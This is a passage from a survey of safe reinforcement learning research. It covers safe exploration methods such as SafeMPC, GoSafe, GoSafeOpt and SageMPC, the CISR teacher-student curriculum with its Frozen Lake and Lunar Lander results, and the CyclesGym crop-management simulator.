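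A Gaussian process predicts where the machine will be after each action. SafeMPC encloses the possible states in an ellipsoid, then calculates a new ellipsoid for each planned action that contains every plausible result. Every ellipsoid must satisfy the constraints, and the last must lie inside the safe region. If SafeMPC can't find a new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one and then switches to the backup controller.

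In tests on a simulated pendulum with plans of one to five steps, the algorithm explored best with four-step plans. One-step plans kept the pendulum too close to the safe region, while the uncertainty at the end of five-step plans was often too large for the algorithm to certify that the pendulum could return to that region.

The method builds on the confidence intervals from the 2017 paper. It needs a safe region and a backup controller from the start, which Koller and colleagues concede are difficult to find for general systems. Researchers still use this formulation. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), for example, combines SafeMPC with a GP designed to handle more data.

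### Finding safe controllers that are far apart

SafeOpt, the safe version of Bayesian optimization, needs no model of the machine, but it searches outward from settings already known to be safe. If a better group of settings lies beyond a band of unsafe ones, SafeOpt will never find it.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) overcame this limit in *GoSafe*, which Turchetta co-authored. SafeOpt assumes that a trial can't be interrupted, but a robot's computer can monitor the trial and intervene. GoSafe first learns which states its known controllers can recover from. It then tries settings that may be unsafe, and switches to a backup controller if the robot gets too close to the edge of the recoverable states. If the trial ends without an intervention, GoSafe has found a new safe setting and can explore around it. It is guaranteed to find the best setting only if the robot can run that setting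 without leaving the recoverable states.

On a real Furuta pendulum, GoSafe found a second safe group of settings and a slightly better controller there, without ever dropping the pole. A standard method that discourages failures but does not rule them out found a similarly good controller in 28 iterations in one run and 18 in another. It failed 10 times in the first run and 7 in the second. GoSafe was much slower, spending 120 iterations on safe exploration before it began its global search. The GoSafe paper cites SafeMDP, GoOSE, the 2017 stability paper and the robustness paper.

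GoSafe searches a grid that covers states as well as settings, so it becomes impractical with more than about three state variables. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) removed this limit in *GoSafeOpt*, which appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. Their algorithm records the states the robot passes through during safe trials instead of searching for recoverable states. If the robot once passed safely through a state under a given controller, that controller can serve as the backup there later, however the robot arrived.

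During a risky trial, the algorithm compares the robot's state with these records. Suppose a stored controller has a guaranteed safety margin of 0.5, the margin can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the robot can move at most 0.05 units before the next check. At a distance of 0.1 from the stored state, the margin could shrink by 2 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.3, so the trial continues. At a distance of 0.25, it could shrink by 0.6, which is more than the full margin, so the algorithm switches to a backup unless another record is close enough.

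Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a robot arm with six state variables. In one simulated task, 99.9% of trials were safe, or about 4 failures in 4,000. There were no failures in a second simulated task or in three runs of 50 iterations on a real arm near a wall. The real arm followed its path more closely than it did with the manufacturer's settings.

GoSafeOpt tuned only two to four numbers in these tasks, whereas the neural network in the 2017 simulation had over 1,000 weights. The 2017 method can improve a complicated policy on a machine with few state variables, while GoSafeOpt handles more state variables but a much simpler policy.

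GoSafeOpt also needs a safe initial controller, a limit on how rough the safety function is, and a limit on how far the robot can move between measurements. Sukhija and colleagues write that such assumptions are crucial for the guarantees but hard to verify in practice. They chose settings in a simulator and then adjusted them in careful trials on the arm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* estimates the roughness limit from data instead of assuming it, with statistical guarantees on the estimate.

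### Guaranteed exploration beyond the grid

In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), including Turchetta, return to the rover's problem of exploring a place with unknown hazards. They point out that earlier methods that guaranteed full exploration relied on a grid and simple moves such as left or right. Their algorithm, SageMPC, plans continuous paths for machines with realistic dynamics, and they demonstrated it on a model of a car. Like SafeMDP, it takes measurements only at places it can safely reach and return from.

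Their proof that exploration ends doesn't depend on the number of grid cells. The agent measures only at points where the confidence interval is at least $\epsilon$ wide, so $n$ measurements must satisfy

$$n\,\epsilon^2 \leq C\,\beta_n\gamma_n$$

where $C$ depends on the measurement noise and $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ measurements can provide. For common kernels, the right side grows more slowly than $n$. If it were $0.5\sqrt{n}$ and $\epsilon$ were 0.1, for instance, the agent could take at most 2,500 measurements before its uncertainty fell below $\epsilon$ throughout the region it had certified as safe.

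SageMPC lets the agent measure at any sufficiently uncertain point, whereas earlier proofs required the most uncertain one. A car can therefore take useful measurements along its way instead of crossing the map for each one. But the method assumes that the agent knows the machine's dynamics exactly and only has to learn where the hazards are.

Prajapat, Krause and two of the same co-authors, without Turchetta, dropped this assumption in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025). Their agent learns the dynamics while staying safe, but it still has to start in a known safe set. They compare this requirement to the one in the 2017 stability paper.

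Krause's group has also worked on larger learning problems without Turchetta. *ActSafe* (2024), which cites GoSafeOpt, learns a probabilistic model of the machine and plans its exploration in that model, so it needs neither a Lyapunov function nor a grid. It too requires safe initial knowledge. It explores without regard to reward and guarantees good performance only for its final policy. According to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), it may therefore perform poorly while still learning.

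That paper introduces SOOPER, which also aims for good performance during learning. SOOPER starts from a cautious policy, such as one trained in a simulator, and falls back on it when exploration becomes too risky. It can improve on a mediocre starting policy, but its safety guarantee depends on that policy being safe. The paper cites SafeMDP among methods for discrete problems.

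## Can a teacher or a simulator make trial and error less dangerous?

Most of the methods above rely on a smoothness assumption that Turchetta and colleagues reject for self-driving cars in their 2020 curriculum paper. Turchetta co-authored all four papers they cite as making this assumption, including those on SafeMDP and GoOSE.

Their alternative, CISR (Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement learning), lets the agent make mistakes but catches it before it does damage. They compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels and later with a parent running alongside. The parent doesn't need to be able to ride. In CISR, the agent is called the student, and a second program, the teacher, chooses which safeguard is active at each stage.

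### How the teacher and student work

The student's task is a constrained MDP, in which the policy must earn as much reward as possible while keeping an expected cost below a limit. The cost is the number of visits to unsafe states. Each visit ends the episode (one attempt at the task), so a limit of $\kappa = 0.1$ means the student may fail in at most 10% of episodes.

A safeguard, or intervention, consists of a set of trigger states and a reset rule. Whenever the student enters a trigger state, the teacher moves it to a safe state according to the rule. A student could learn to rely on these rescues, so under each intervention $i$, the expected number of rescues per episode must stay below $\tau_i$, and the expected number of failures despite the teacher must stay below $\kappa_i$.

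To enforce the limits, the student's learning algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward for each rescue or failure. It raises the penalty while the student exceeds a limit. When the teacher switches to another intervention, the student keeps the policy it has learned.

The teacher chooses interventions according to a curriculum policy. If it may switch interventions once, four numbers define the policy: the first intervention, the second, the reward the student must reach before the switch, and the rate of rescues the student must not exceed. Two switches require seven numbers. The teacher tunes these numbers by Bayesian optimization. In each trial, it trains students from scratch under one policy and scores that policy by their final performance.

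### Two conditions for safety

Turchetta and colleagues proved one proposition about safety during training and another about safety afterwards. Training is safe if every unsafe state is a trigger state and the student can't reach an unsafe state in one step from outside the trigger states. On a grid where the student moves one cell at a time, a ring of trigger cells around each hazard is enough. If the student could move two cells at once, it could jump over the ring, and the proposition would no longer apply.

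The other proposition concerns the student's final policy once the teacher has gone. This policy is safe in the original task if

$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \leq \kappa$$

Suppose the original task allows failures in 10% of episodes. If the student needs at most 0.08 rescues per episode on average and fails despite the teacher in at most 2% of episodes, the total is at most 0.10 and the condition holds. The teacher changes nothing before the first rescue in an episode, so without the teacher the student would still enter a trigger state in at most 8% of episodes. Even if all of those ended in failure, other failures would add at most 2%, keeping the total within 10%.

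Neither proof relies on smoothness or a statistical model of the danger. But the second applies only to students that have met both limits by the end of training, and Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that some may not.

### Frozen Lake

The first test was a 10 by 10 grid in which the student had to reach a goal without falling into a lake. The student moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and slipped sideways the other 20%. The teacher had three interventions. Two were soft resets, which returned the student to its previous position when it came within one or two cells of a lake. The third was a hard reset, which sent it back to the start when it came within one cell.

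| Teaching method in Frozen Lake | Success after training | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized curriculum | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset at one cell | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset at two cells | 82.7% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0.0% | 0 |
| Teacher that starts afresh with each student | 57.4% | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,076 |

The optimized curriculum began with a soft reset and then switched to the hard one. Students who trained only with the hard reset went back to the start so often that they never learned to reach the goal. Students who trained with the soft reset found the goal but got used to carrying on after a mistake, which they could not do without the teacher. The switch let students find the goal first and then practise under conditions closer to the real task.

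### Lunar Lander

In the second test, the student had to land a spacecraft on a flat pad. The ground around the pad was rugged and changed in every episode, and the student could not sense its distance from the ground. The teacher's two interventions, Narrow and Wide, each kept the craft inside a funnel above the pad. The map was 2 units across. At a height of 0.3, Narrow let the craft drift up to 0.015 units beyond the edge of the pad, while Wide allowed up to 0.6. Both also intervened if the craft came down over the pad too fast or at too steep a tilt.

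Under Narrow alone, students learned quickly but saw little of the map, and their success rate ended at 72.4%. Wide was closer to the real task but made exploration harder, and students reached 81.4%. The optimized curriculum started with Narrow and switched to Wide.

| Students in Lunar Lander | Success with curriculum | Success without teacher | Training failures with curriculum | Training failures without teacher |
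|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.4% | 90.1% | 1.6 | 1,228.8 |
| Noisy position sensors | 86.7% | 85.5% | 2.95 | 1,651.9 |
| Smaller neural network | 92.2% | 92.4% | 2.2 | 1,368.1 |

The failures are averages per student. They aren't zero because these interventions, unlike the ones in Frozen Lake, could not catch every mistake.

Turchetta and colleagues optimized the curriculum only for the standard students, then used it unchanged on the other two kinds. In robotics, an engineer might similarly tune a curriculum on one machine and apply it to others with different sensors. The teacher still had exact positions when it trained the students with noisy sensors, much as a laboratory might have motion-capture cameras that are not available later. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three separately optimized teachers, the students with noisy sensors succeeded 83.4% of the time,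 compared with 86.0% without a teacher. The curriculum may therefore slightly reduce performance, but the reduction in training failures was just as large.

### What the teacher needs

CISR needs someone to supply interventions that already work. The teacher doesn't need to know how the environment behaves or how to perform the task, but whoever designs the interventions may need some local knowledge of the dangers and the dynamics. Turchetta and colleagues point to existing systems that avoid collisions or keep aircraft from stalling. For a self-driving car, CISR can replace the smoothness assumption only if a reliable collision-avoidance system is available.

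The resets in the experiments were also easier than real ones. In Lunar Lander, the simulator moved the craft to a safe position and set its speed and tilt to zero. A real craft would need time, fuel and a controller capable of the manoeuvre.

The teacher used 30 students to search for a curriculum in Frozen Lake and 140 in Lunar Lander, where it tried 14 curriculum policies on 10 students each. If those 140 students averaged 1.0 to 3.4 crashes each, the rates under Narrow and Wide, the search caused roughly 140 to 480 crashes during training, still fewer than a single student had without a teacher. But this count excludes crashes in the tests used to score each curriculum, in which trained students flew without protection in the original environment. The paper describes a way to run these tests under a safe intervention, but the experiments did not use it.

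The standard students still failed 10.5% of the time once the teacher stopped supervising them. Students trained without a teacher failed 7.9% of the time, so most of these failures probably come from the difficulty of the task or from the learning algorithm. CISR made training much safer here, but its students still failed too often to be trusted with a real spacecraft.

### Other ways to build a safe curriculum

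Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, compared CISR with their own method, Simmer, which needs neither resets nor a teacher trained on earlier students. Simmer gives the agent a safety budget, the total cost it may incur in an episode, and tells it how much is left. The budget starts strict and is relaxed if the agent stays within it. CISR can start leniently because its teacher steps in to rescue the student, a protection that Simmer lacks.

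In six simulated robot tasks, Simmer reduced the rate of safety costs during training by 22% to 30% compared with the same learning algorithm without it. This is a much smaller improvement than CISR's, and Sootla and colleagues say their approach cannot avoid an initial burst of violations. They recommend Simmer for a new task that little is known about, and CISR when a curriculum from another task can be reused. They add that Simmer could also benefit from resets.

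Toonen and Simão, in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (2025), object that CISR needs extra agents to train the main one, and that it treats only unrecoverable states as unsafe. The first objection is fair, and the second is partly right because CISR counts only failures that end an episode, so it cannot limit small amounts that add up, such as energy use. Toonen and Simão instead train a single agent in a series of increasingly hazardous environments. The agent moves to the next one after completing enough rounds of training within acceptable safety limits.

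A curriculum of easier tasks can still be unsafe. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a maze, where a standard curriculum moved the agent's goal step by step towards its final position and put many of the intermediate goals inside a hazardous area. The paper's method first chooses tasks with low safety costs, then tasks with high rewards, and only then approaches the final task. In the maze, it led the agent around the hazards. It had the fewest violations of the curriculum methods compared, and unlike CISR it never has to take control from the student. But it needs a training environment that someone can adjust, for example by removing pedestrians from a road.

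Like CISR, *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) starts with lenient constraints and gradually tightens them during training, until they match those in deployment. It also applies this idea to shortening the reasoning of language models. How much any curriculum helps depends on the task. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe RL, training on easier levels first improved results in a walking task and a humanoid task, but not in a simple navigation task.

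### A simulated farm

A single trial on a farm takes a season, and too much fertilizer can pollute the groundwater. Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues therefore moved all the trial and error into a simulator in *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym* (2022).

CyclesGym connects RL algorithms to Cycles, an existing crop growth model. Cycles calculates day by day how plants grow and how water, energy, carbon and nitrogen move through the crop and soil. The user chooses what the agent can observe, such as the weather, the crop's stage of growth and the nitrogen in the soil. This choice matters because some measurements require expensive soil surveys on a real farm. The agent's actions can include planting, fertilizing, irrigating and tilling.

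The experiments used profit as the reward. CyclesGym can also frame the task as a constrained MDP, with limits on fertilizer use or on nitrogen lost to water and air. Turchetta and colleagues consider such limits a more principled way to represent environmental rules than subtracting penalties from profit, but did not use them in these experiments.

Earlier simulators of this kind covered one season and one crop. They left out a large part of farming, because each year's decisions change the soil for the next. Soybeans, for example, add nitrogen to the soil, so maize planted the following year needs less fertilizer. An agent trained on only one year at a time cannot learn to plant soybeans for this purpose.

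### How much fertilizer, and which crop?

In the first experiment, the agent grew maize in Rock Springs, Pennsylvania, using weather records from 1980 to 2005. Each week it chose one of 11 amounts of nitrogen, from 0 to 150 kilograms per hectare. Its reward was the value of the harvest minus the cost of the nitrogen. Each agent trained for 3,000 simulated years.

| Average yearly profit per hectare | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
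|---|---|---|---|
| RL agent | $2,050 | $2,030 | $2,030 |
| RL agent that sees only the date and its past fertilizer use | $2,040 | $2,010 | $1,990 |
| RL agent trained on single years | $2,050 | $1,930 | $1,740 |
| Fixed schedule from Pennsylvania farming advice | $1,860 | $1,650 | $1,570 |
| No fertilizer | $740 | $470 | $380 |

The RL agent earned about 10% more than the recommended schedule over one year and 29% more over five. The agent trained on single years did much worse over five years, which supports the case for longer simulations. But an agent that could see neither the weather nor the crop earned almost as much as one that could, so most of the gain came from finding a more profitable schedule rather than from adapting to field conditions.

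The agent's advantage over the recommended schedule is also less impressive than it looks. The farming advice takes account of environmental rules, while the agent was rewarded only for profit and typically used much more nitrogen. It fertilized more often than most farmers would, because the reward ignored the cost of labour and machines. With a fixed cost of $50 per hectare for each application, the agent made $1,870 in a one-year test, compared with $1,760 for the recommended schedule. The agent without weather information did better than both, at $1,970.

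In the second experiment, the agent decided each spring whether to plant maize or soybeans, and in which week, without fertilizer. It learned to plant mostly soybeans with an occasional year of maize. On the training weather it earned $1,350 per hectare a year, compared with $1,300 for planting soybeans every year. An agent that saw only the history of its own crops earned slightly more, $1,360. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the soil measurements left out important information that the crop history captured indirectly, such as the remains of earlier soybean crops.

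The advantage did not last in the hardest test, which used a different location and 36 years of weather. There the agent averaged $1,130, less than the $1,190 earned by a fixed rotation of two years of soybeans and one of maize. One of the agent's five training runs produced only $740.

The planting dates show how a simulator's errors can mislead an agent. The agent usually planted soybeans around the start of April, which gave them longer to grow. In reality, frost can kill a crop planted that early, but this never happened in the simulations. Turchetta and colleagues suspect that Cycles may underestimate cold damage. If so, a farmer who followed the agent's policy could lose the crop to frost.

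Turchetta and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about how their policies would perform on a real farm. They warn that the gap between simulation and reality is larger in farming than in typical RL applications such as robotics, and recommend calibrating crop models with field data and developing algorithms that tolerate simulator errors. They also suggest learning from historical farm records, which would require no new experiments.

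### Later farming simulators

CyclesGym keeps the genetics of the crops fixed, but Turchetta also co-authored ChromaX (2023), a simulator for plant breeding programmes.

Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025) introduced WOFOSTGym, a simulator with 23 annual crops and two perennials, pears and jujubes. It can simulate several farms at once and ran a season of maize in 0.34 seconds, compared with 2.08 for CyclesGym. They describe CyclesGym as limited to soybeans and maize, but its users can add other species, and Turchetta and colleagues also tested it with ryegrass and winter peas as cover crops. CyclesGym remains the better choice for studying crop rotation, which WOFOSTGym does not yet support.

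Solow and colleagues also tested whether a penalty could keep an agent within an environmental limit. Their agent grew potatoes and lost 10,000 points of reward whenever fertilizer ran off the field. The trained agent still caused some runoff, even when it could observe both the rainfall and the fertilizer on the soil surface.
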